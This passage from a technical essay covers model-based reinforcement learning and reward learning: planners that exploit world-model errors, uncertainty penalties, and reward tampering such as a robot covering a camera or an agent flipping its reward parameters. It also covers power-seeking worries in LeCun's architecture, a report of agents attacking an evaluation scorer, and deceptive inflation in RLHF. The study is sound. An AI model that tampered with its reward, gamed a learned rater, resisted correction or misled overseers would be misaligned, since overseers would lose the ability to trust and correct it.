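For example, suppose that on a damp day the robot's true probability of falling on the stairs is 0.25, so the ramp is better. A model that assumes 0.19 predicts falls more accurately than one that assumes 0.35, but the robot takes the stairs if it plans with the first model, at an average loss of 0.5, and takes the ramp if it plans with the second.

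Lambert and colleagues tested the connection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making the Half-Cheetah run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared each model's log-likelihood, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, with the reward a planner earned using it. More accurate models tended to yield higher reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data covering the full range of states and actions. In the pole task, they also tested models repeatedly during training on the wider data, and reward peaked at a very different point from predictive accuracy.

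In another experiment, they adjusted only the last layer of a pole-balancing model, about 1 per cent of its parameters, looking for changes that lowered the reward without making predictions on recorded data worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log-likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions were similar before and after, except for one peak. Because the model was damaged deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does show that a good prediction score can't rule one out.

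Their remedy weights transitions near the best course of behaviour more heavily in training. This helped the planner learn pole-balancing from less data, but the planner did worse when the data stayed too close to that course, because it then had no reliable predictions for small deviations. The method also requires knowing the best behaviour in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of proposed solutions, still described the best way to learn a model as an open question.

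### Adding a cost for uncertainty

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a cost for uncertain predictions. In the example with unfamiliar plans, adding twice the standard deviation would raise the lowest predicted cost among them from about 1.5 to about 3.5. The planner would then choose the familiar plan, which has a cost of 3.

In 2020 two groups developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

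r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

which in terms of cost means adding λu(s, a). Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the price of uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and R, they take λ = γR/(1 − γ), the most that misplaced probability can be worth in later rewards. If u is never below the true total-variation error, the penalised return of any policy in the model is no higher than its true return. Maximising it therefore raises a guaranteed minimum.

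This penalty can be very large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and estimate u from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same records. Their estimate is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

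The penalty often helped a lot. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle after its model had learned only from records of robots running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with MOPO and 14 with the earlier, penalty-free method that MOPO extends. The best recorded run scored 2,312, so the penalty didn't limit the robot to copying those runs.

But caution can lower performance. On the Hopper task, with records from a mixture of expert and weaker policies, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The method without a penalty scored 56.0, although its results varied widely between runs, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. The robot with the stairs and the ramp could also become too cautious. If it has climbed the stairs many times in rain but never tried the ramp, any penalty above 3 on the ramp will keep it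 on the stairs.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharper boundary, treating an action as unknown if the models in an ensemble disagree about its result by more than a threshold. In its modified model, an unknown action leads to an absorbing state called HALT, with a reward of −κ at every step. The zero point matters here too, because if HALT had a reward of 0 and all other rewards were negative, the agent would seek out unknown actions.

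Their bound on the loss includes the term

[2R/(1 − γ)] E[γᵀ]

where rewards lie between −R and R, and T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. The loss can be large if the best policy soon leaves familiar territory, and no amount of planning can fix this. In their experiments, the Half-Cheetah scored 6,028 when the records came from a partly trained policy and 2,698 when they came from a random one.

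The same planner without any safeguard often did well at first, but on three of the four robots its true performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement inside the model. With MOReL, performance rose almost steadily. On the Hopper records where MOPO scored 23.7, MOReL scored 108.7, so pessimism doesn't inevitably lead to a result as poor as MOPO's there. MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four Half-Cheetah datasets, by 0.2 to 13 points.

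*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different training method, proximal policy optimisation, and applies the combination to real robots.

### How current systems plan

Newer world models learn from video, and some plan without a reward. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced, controls a robot arm. An encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into lists of numbers that represent the scenes. The world model then predicts how a series of actions would change the current representation. The cost of the series is

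c(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted representation after T actions and that of the goal. This follows the architecture that Yann LeCun has proposed, in which an agent computes costs from its own predictions.

V-JEPA 2-AC uses the cross-entropy method to find a low-cost series of actions. It samples many series, keeps the ones with the lowest predicted costs, samples new ones near them and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting series, then plans again from a new image. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning this way takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating future video takes about 4 minutes.

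The goal image replaces the reward, but the objective depends on what the encoder represents. If two scenes have the same representation, the planner scores them equally. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, note that training a model to predict representations doesn't explicitly encourage it to keep the information a robot needs. They add two training objectives, one for recovering the action from successive representations and one for aligning the representations with the physical state. Their planner succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at a pushing task and 87 per cent of attempts at moving a cube. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps Meta's encoder and the same kind of planner, but trains the predictor on a much larger collection of demonstrations from several types of robot.

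Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), trains a policy inside its world model beforehand instead of searching for actions at each step. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. It did much better than VPT, OpenAI's earlier offline agent, while using a hundredth of the data. The simulation lemma could not have guaranteed this success over such a long task, but it describes only the worst case.

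### When more planning makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how searching for longer affects a planner's success. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach the position in a goal image. In each round, the cross-entropy method sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted costs. In each of 148 problems, they carried out the plan from every round. The share of successful plans peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout.

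Part of the explanation is an error in the data. In the video, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned from both and underestimated how far actions would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.82.

They also compared predicted and true costs within single rounds. In round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, 44 per cent did, and the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors, as in the example with 100 plans.

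The problem wasn't limited to one task. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the planner later failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent of them. Frequent replanning can hide the failures. On Wall, the standard procedure stops after 10 rounds and plans again, and the agent reached the goal in 88 per cent of problems by its second plan. Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour when a planner optimises a learned reward model, where researchers call it over-optimisation.

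#### Checking a plan against its own prediction

One safeguard is to limit the search to familiar actions. On Wall, keeping every action within the range of the training data raised success after 30 rounds to 0.52. On a robot-arm task with a cube, it slightly lowered success, because most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted. *Back on Track* (2026) likewise finds that starting the search from actions like those in the data reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

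Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the total of the actions between two successive predicted states. If this total differs from the planned one, the planner adds a cost. On Wall, this raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 without changing the world model. Penalizing disagreement among five models gave a success rate of only 0.61, perhaps because models trained on the same wrong positions tend to make the same mistake.

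The check is another form of caution, and it can lower the success rate. On the six combinations that rarely lost solved problems, it brought no significant gain, and on one of them success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The paper recommends using the check only where a test shows that longer planning does harm.

#### Repairing the model

Sometimes the model's mistake is so basic that a better search can't help. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm even when the gripper missed it. The remedy was to run the planner, record its failures, train the model on them and retrain the planner. On the harder problems, success rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with this model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another. The paper doesn't establish when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

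*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a similar failure on a humanoid robot. In the model, moving a hand into a lifting pose made a box jump into the robot's grasp. The researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot to collect data on these attempts, and the retrained model no longer made the mistake. This works well when a failed attempt does little harm, as with the box. A robot that had to fall down the stairs to correct its estimate of the fall probability would incur a penalty of 11 with each fall.

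A model can also become more pessimistic without becoming more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) carries out altered robot actions to see whether they succeed, then retrains robot world models on the replays. According to the paper, lower optimism alone doesn't show that a model has improved. If the stair-climbing robot's model raised its fall probability to 0.5 in all weather, it would be right in rain but too pessimistic on dry days, when it would still send the robot up the ramp. The retrained models distinguish success from failure better, but it is not yet known whether they improve a robot's control.

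*RENEW* (2026) avoids further demonstrations by asking people about the transitions where the model is most uncertain. The aim is to correct violations of physics that people recognise at once. People give preferences, as in RLHF, but their answers correct the model's predictions of what will happen and leave the objective unchanged.

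## Rewards that are received and costs that are computed

A robot receives a cost when it falls on the stairs and then gets a penalty of 11, but it computes a cost when it predicts a fall and applies its own cost function to the prediction. Either number could be written as a reward instead, so the difference between receiving and computing doesn't depend on the sign.

Received costs can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose two robots start in rain with the dry-weather cost estimate of 2 for the stairs. The first computes this estimate from a fall probability of 0.1 that it never updates, so it keeps climbing the stairs however often it falls. The second moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each cost it receives. If it falls on its first climb, its estimate rises to 2 + 0.2 × (11 − 2) = 3.8. This is more than the ramp's cost of 3, so it switches to the ramp.

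The first robot could also count its falls and correct its estimate of how likely a fall is, but that would not correct a mistake in the cost function. If the designer had accidentally given a fall a cost of 0 and a safe climb a cost of 1, the robot would compute a lower expected cost for the stairs the more often it fell.

### A parcel and a camera

A received cost comes from an instrument that the agent may be able to interfere with. Suppose a robot has ten steps to carry a parcel from a hallway to an office. The designer wants each step to cost 1 if the parcel is still in the hallway when the step begins. A camera films the hallway, and a program assigns a cost of 1 whenever the image shows a parcel. Delivering the parcel takes four steps, and covering the camera takes one. The robot's world model is perfect, so it correctly predicts the parcel's position, the camera's images and the costs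 the program assigns.

| Plan | Cost received from the program | Cost computed from the parcel's position | Cost computed from the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that minimises the cost it receives covers the camera. It has planned correctly, since the program would then assign it a cost of only 1. A robot that applies the designer's cost to the parcel's predicted position delivers the parcel. The two objectives give the same cost whenever the camera has a clear view, so tests in which the robot can't reach the camera would not distinguish them.

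Computing the cost internally isn't enough to prevent the problem. In the last column, the robot applies its own function to the image it predicts, and a covered camera shows no parcel. Planning isn't enough either, because a robot can use its world model to predict the charges it will receive. To prevent this interference, the robot has to score the parcel's position itself.

Errors in the model affect computed costs more than received costs. If the model wrongly predicted that the robot could throw the parcel into the office in one step, the robot would compute a cost of 1 for that plan and throw the parcel. If the parcel then stayed in the hallway, the true cost would be 10. A robot learning from received costs would have received that 10 from the program and learned that throwing doesn't work.

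### Scoring the future with the current function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. It separates tampering with the reward function's input, as when the robot covers the camera, from tampering with the function itself. For example, certain sequences of moves in some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code, which a capable program could use to raise its own score. The AI evaluation organisation METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that AI agents that carried out an attack during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

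Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a particular square. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both numbers to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

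This agent maximises the total

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is for an agent choosing at step k to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent uses its current reward function to score every state it predicts, so replacing the function later can't directly raise the score.

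Replacing the function could still affect the score indirectly, because the agent's later actions would follow the new function. One version of the agent takes this into account. It scores higher under its present function if that function also governs its later actions, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions, whatever happens. This version has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the numbers itself, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

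The first version protects a good function from accidental changes, while the second lets people correct a bad one. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, whose updates assume the best next action, may already resemble the second version. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the next action taken, may resemble the first.

#### What the method assumes

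The method assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward for a state must also depend only on the state, not on which function is in force. A bonus for keeping the same function would break this assumption. The version that takes later changes into account also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

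The argument rests on causal diagrams. If no causal path runs from an action, through the future reward function, to the score, the agent can't gain by changing the function. That rules out one incentive, but it doesn't show how to train a capable agent that has this objective or make the current function right. Everitt and colleagues leave that last problem open.

They also consider agents that treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and people's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. It can prepare for corrections without resisting them, but it relies on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to what people want. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

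#### Scoring beliefs instead of images

Current-reward-function optimisation alone would not stop the robot from covering the camera, because doing so changes only the reward function's input. For this case, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. The robot saw the parcel before it covered the camera, so it should still believe that the parcel is in the hallway.

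This works only if the robot's beliefs track the parcel. Many world models learn by predicting future observations. If the robot might uncover the camera later, the model has to retain information about the parcel to predict what the camera will show. But if the cover is permanent, every later image is black, and the model can predict them all without that information.

The reward function also has to match the way beliefs are encoded. Suppose a belief consists of two numbers, the probability that a parcel is in the hallway followed by the probability that it is in the office, and the cost is the first number. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the parcel is in the hallway has the belief (0.9, 0.1) and a cost of 0.9. If retraining swapped the order of the numbers, the same belief would become (0.1, 0.9) and its cost would fall to 0.1, even though the parcel had not moved.

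### LeCun's cost module

V-JEPA 2-AC follows an architecture that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed while he was at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives each state s the cost

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, is fixed and measures the agent's immediate discomfort. It might rise when something hits a robot too hard or the robot's battery runs low. Meta AI's summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, also mentions violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. The intrinsic cost can be negative, to represent pleasure, so it includes what other researchers would call rewards.

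The trainable cost, TC, is a critic's prediction of future intrinsic costs. A memory stores each state with its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to predict the cost of a later state from an earlier one. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and stored costs. Like a value function, the critic lets the agent account for consequences beyond the end of its plan.

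The agent plans much as V-JEPA 2-AC does, but it adds up the costs of all the states it predicts instead of scoring only the last one. It replans after each action or two, a way of planning that control engineers call model-predictive control.

Because every part of the system is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. For example, suppose a robot at position 4 has to reach position 10, and an action a moves it to 4 + a. If the cost is the squared distance from the target, staying still has a cost of 36, and the slope of the cost at that point is −12, so the robot can tell that moving forwards would reduce the cost. If it only received the cost of 36 after staying still, it would have to try another action, such as a = 1, and compare the new cost of 25 with the old one to find out which way to go.

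V-JEPA 2-AC samples actions instead of calculating slopes. LeCun accepts that slopes may be of little use when a small change in an action makes the cost jump, and that the agent would then need other search methods.

#### Why LeCun prefers planning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, as LeCun describes it, the environment itself is the intrinsic cost module, so the agent can learn about its costs only by acting, which can be slow and dangerous. A self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid, which a person can predict. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that a reward supplies only a few bits of information, and only for some samples, while predicting hidden parts of a video or text supplies millions of bits per sample.

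These are good reasons to learn a world model mostly from observation. LeCun accepts that reinforcement learning with a model could need far fewer trials, but argues that the reward would then play only a minor part, because most of the learning would come from predicting the world. His argument is about efficiency and doesn't address tampering. A robot could learn an excellent model by watching videos and need few trials, but if it used that model to plan how to maximise the reward it receives, it would still cover the camera.

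Dawid and LeCun say that planning avoids trials because the agent knows its cost function. The agent knows the function in the sense that it can calculate it, but the function may still not match what the designer wants. LeCun also says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. That would prevent tampering, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a bad function. In the grid world, an agent with an immutable version of the original function would gather rocks forever.

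The intrinsic cost can also change, because it is a weighted sum of terms and another module, the configurator, can adjust the weights to suit the task. Suppose a robot has one term for effort, which is 1 for the stairs and 3 for the ramp, and another for damage, which is 10 for a fall. With a weight of 1 on effort and u on damage, the stairs in rain cost 1 + 5u on average. If the configurator lowered u below 0.4, the robot would take the wet stairs, even though neither term had changed. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and doesn't specify how it would choose subgoals.

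### Costs learned from human ratings

LeCun suggests including social terms in the intrinsic cost, so that an agent finds people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He doesn't explain how to compute these terms. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) works through one method that he guesses LeCun has in mind. People rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

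Byrnes argues that this network would have to evaluate situations far from any that people had rated. The critic would have a similar problem, because it learns from the agent's past but has to evaluate plans unlike anything the agent has done. The agent's search makes both problems harder. In one of his examples, an agent finds that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts making them. It then discovers that certain textures in the picture lower the cost even further, because the network scores those images incorrectly. The agent does this without altering the network.

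Even rare errors can matter to an agent that searches. Suppose a learned detector wrongly reports the parcel as delivered in one in 1,000 random arrangements of objects in the hallway. A robot that considered one arrangement would almost never encounter the error, but a robot that considered 5,000 independent arrangements would have an over 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fooled the detector. It would prefer that arrangement to delivery if setting it up took fewer than four steps. Planners exploit a world model's errors in much the same way, but a better world model wouldn't help here because the error is in the detector.

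One response is to penalise unfamiliar states, much as MOPO penalises uncertain predictions. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

More accurate ratings would not solve the whole problem either. An agent that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips might score well on every question, because the people would be happy, free of pain and full of praise. Byrnes also objects to some of the simpler terms. An agent whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to stop people from blocking its recharging, and he thinks many other goals would also give an agent reasons to seek control. This objection applies even if the agent predicts every cost correctly, but it assumes the agent is capable enough to act on such reasons.

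#### Inputs from the world model

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the cost module receives latent variables (the numbers that the perception module and world model use to represent a situation) rather than raw video. LeCun's paper supports this reading. If the latent variables distinguished a happy person in the room from a film of one, the cost function could treat the two differently, and the film might no longer lower the cost.

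Byrnes replied that this might help the learned cost generalise, but he saw no reason for the problem to disappear, since the critic would still have to judge unfamiliar plans. He also thought the ratings could become harder to collect, because latent variables might reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, for example, the cost should perhaps be low when the agent considers their body and high when it considers their mind. To rate such cases, people would need to know what the latent variables mean.

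Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost function could keep working while training changes the latent variables it depends on. The robot whose retraining swaps the two numbers in its belief has the same problem. Another commenter suggested changing the upper levels of the world model slowly enough for the cost function and the people overseeing it to keep up, perhaps with little change over any five years. That might keep the cost function reliable, but the agent would be slow to learn new abstract ideas, and LeCun designed the architecture partly so that agents could learn quickly.

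## What human comparisons reveal

In RLHF, what people's comparisons reveal about a reward depends on what the clips of behaviour show and what people look for in them.

### Fragments, whole courses and gambles

Skalse and colleagues worked out what a learner could deduce from unlimited comparisons if people judge behaviour by its return. Their results cover comparisons of fragments, which can start in any state and stop after any number of steps, and of whole courses of behaviour, which start where the task starts and never stop early. They consider both noisy judges, who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known scale and so sometimes pick the worse option, and noiseless judges, who always pick the better one.

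| Theorem | What people compare | What their answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments, with noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| 3.9 | Whole courses, with noise | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| 3.10 | Fragments, without noise | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
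| 3.11 | Whole courses, without noise | The scale, everything left open by 3.9, and possibly more |
| 3.12 | Gambles over whole courses, without noise | The scale and everything left open by 3.9 |

Comparing fragments reveals more about the reward than comparing whole courses, because a fragment can stop midway. Over a whole course, the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which is the same for both options. When a fragment stops early, the potential of its last state also remains, so shaping changes how people would compare it with other fragments.

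For the robot, a safe climb, a fall and a trip up the ramp are different courses of behaviour, with returns of −1, −11 and −3. A noisy judge with a scale of 1 picks the safe climb over the ramp 88 times in 100, which implies that their returns differ by 2. The same judge picks the fall over the ramp about once in 3,000 comparisons, which implies a difference of 8. Together these answers give the costs of all three outcomes up to a constant. Demonstrations in dry weather could reveal only the average cost of the stairs, but the robot needs to know how the costs of a safe climb and a fall differ when it starts to rain, and the comparisons provide this.

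### Why mistakes are informative

A noiseless judge would also prefer the safe climb to the ramp and the ramp to the fall, but would do so every time. The answers would be the same if a fall cost 4 instead of 11. If the robot used 4, it would calculate an average cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for the stairs in rain and wrongly choose them over the ramp.

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data determine enough about the reward for a learner to find the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is too little to identify the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

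Longer fragments can supply some of this information even when the judge's comparisons are noiseless. Suppose the robot makes many trips and later costs count in full. If a judge prefers three trips up the ramp to one fall, but one fall to four trips, then a fall costs between 9 and 12. Comparing several falls with many trips would narrow the range further. This is why the result for noiseless fragments depends on the environment.

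Gambles give the same information more directly. If someone is indifferent between the ramp and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of a fall and an 80 per cent chance of a safe climb, they must think the ramp's cost is a fifth of the way from the cost of a safe climb to the cost of a fall. If a safe climb costs 1 and the ramp costs 3, a fall costs 11. This works even if the judge makes no mistakes, but the judge has to compare probabilities of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

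The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise. If someone pressed the wrong button one time in ten, however different the clips were, their mistakes could not be used to estimate the size of the difference. Even if the formula is right, measuring large differences requires a lot of data. In 1,000 comparisons of a fall with the ramp, there is about a 70 per cent chance that the judge never picks the fall. If that happens, the results would fit a fall cost of 1,000 as well as one of 11.

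### Judging outcomes or decisions

The theorems assume that people score what happened in a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead score how good the decisions were. The usual account applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the returns of two clips, σ₁ and σ₂. Theirs applies it to the regrets, so the probability of preferring σ₁ is

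P = logistic(regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁)

The regret of a clip is the sum of −A*(s, a) over its steps, so it depends on the dynamics.

Suppose it is raining, and a person sees a clip of the robot climbing the stairs safely beside a clip of it taking the ramp. Someone who judges returns compares −1 for the stairs with −3 for the ramp and picks the stairs with probability 0.88. Someone who judges regret knows that the average cost in rain is 6 for the stairs and 3 for the ramp. The regret is therefore 3 for the stairs and 0 for the ramp, and this person picks the stairs with probability 0.05, even though the robot climbed them safely.

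The table gives the probability that each person prefers the stairs when the other clip shows the ramp.

| What happens on the stairs | Judging returns, any weather | Judging regret, dry | Judging regret, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe climb | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Fall | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

If people judge regret, which depends on the weather but not on the outcome, no number of comparisons in dry weather will reveal how the average cost of 2 divides between safe climbs and falls. If they judge returns, which depend on the outcome regardless of the weather, comparisons in one kind of weather are enough.

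Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies in the environment where people made the comparisons, with or without noise. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so these clips rank highest. Comparisons based on return can fail to identify the optimal policies in several settings. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either −10 or a prize with equal probability. Someone who compares returns without error gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action has the higher expected return only when the prize is 11.

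Comparing returns from clips of equal length also can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, as the looping example showed. If each clip has only one step, the comparisons give no information about the discount factor either, because there are no later rewards to discount.

#### Clips that stop early

Knox and colleagues' simplest argument for regret uses a pair of clips from a deterministic task. Each clip has two steps, with a reward of −1 per step, so the returns are equal. The agent moves towards its goal in one clip, with a regret of 0, and away from it in the other, with a regret of 4. If people choose by return, they should be evenly split, but if they choose by regret, 98 per cent should prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

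In another pair, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it crashes, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, since nothing bad has happened in it yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because they consider what will happen next.

If nothing is random, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [return + V*(end)]

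so judging regret amounts to adding the value of the last state to the return and subtracting the value of the first. When both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, these values cancel from the comparison and the two accounts agree. In an environment with chance, people could use this same formula and so take account of where a clip starts and ends, but still give credit for luck. They would then prefer the safe climb in rain with probability 0.88, just like someone who judges returns.

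#### What people did in an experiment

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips of a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants recruited online learned these amounts as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

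On preferences that neither account had been fitted to, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for returns, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret gave the choices people made a probability of roughly 0.57, and returns gave them roughly 0.54. Regret was better, but neither account predicted individual choices well.

The difference mattered more when the researchers learned rewards from small amounts of data. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret account led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the return account, while with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the return account. Without that batch, the return account's policies did worse than random driving.

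This is good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends. It isn't evidence about luck, because the van always moved as directed. We can't tell from the experiment whether someone who watches a safe climb in rain would praise the outcome or criticise the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that instructions or the interface can influence which. The researchers also taught participants the rewards, so the study tested how people express a known objective, not what they want.

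Regret is harder to use than returns. To calculate it, a learner needs the optimal values for its current guess at the reward, and these change whenever the guess changes. Knox and colleagues approximated the optimal values from the values of a fixed set of policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a later method, contrastive preference learning, that avoids this calculation by learning a policy directly from preferences. The paper also acknowledges that returns remain appealing because learning a reward from them is simpler and much existing research relies on them.

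### Mistaking regret for reward

Developers usually fit a function g so that its totals over the clips account for people's choices, and then use g as a reward. If people judge returns, g is the reward, apart from whatever the comparisons leave open. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, points out that if people judge regret, the same calculation gives the optimal advantage instead. Developers couldn't tell from the fitting procedure which of the two they had learned.

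An exact advantage function works well as a reward in the environment where people made the comparisons, but it can fail in a new one. A robot that learned the dry-weather advantages would still take the stairs in rain. If people made the comparisons in rain instead, the robot would learn an advantage of −3 for the stairs and 0 for the ramp, so it would take the ramp even on dry days, at a loss of 1.

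Recognising that people judged regret doesn't recover the missing information. As with demonstrations, the learner would need comparisons in both kinds of weather.

Errors in the learned function can also cause trouble when the environment stays the same. If the estimated advantage of the best action is slightly above 0 in some states, an agent may be able to earn a positive total by repeating a loop, and it will then never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should keep going. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state avoids this problem because it doesn't add up advantages across steps.

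Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with preferences generated by computer from regret. The methods performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those 75, the best total available from a loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward there, moved the highest advantages closer to 0 but not exactly to 0.

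A program also learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, because an advantage is an immediate measure of how good an action is. This may explain why fitting returns has worked well in practice even if people judge by regret. But all these tests used the same environment for learning and acting.

### When people see only part of what happened

Judging regret requires a world model, and people's models can be wrong. Someone who judges regret but doesn't know the stairs are wet will prefer the safe climb to the ramp with probability 0.73 instead of 0.05. A learner that assumes this person's world model is correct will infer that the stairs are the better route in rain.

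Someone who judges returns has the same problem when a clip doesn't show everything. If the camera stops filming halfway up the stairs, the judge has to guess whether the robot fell. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF learns from such guesses. In their model, a person sees an observation o, forms a belief about which course of behaviour s produced it, and scores o by the average return under that belief:

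G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Here G is the true return and B(s′ | o) is the probability that a person who observes o gives to each possible course of events s′. Standard RLHF assumes that people saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the agent to maximise G_obs.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, a policy scores higher on G_obs and leads people to overestimate its return by more on average. In overjustification, a policy leads people to underestimate its return by less, but has a lower true return. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

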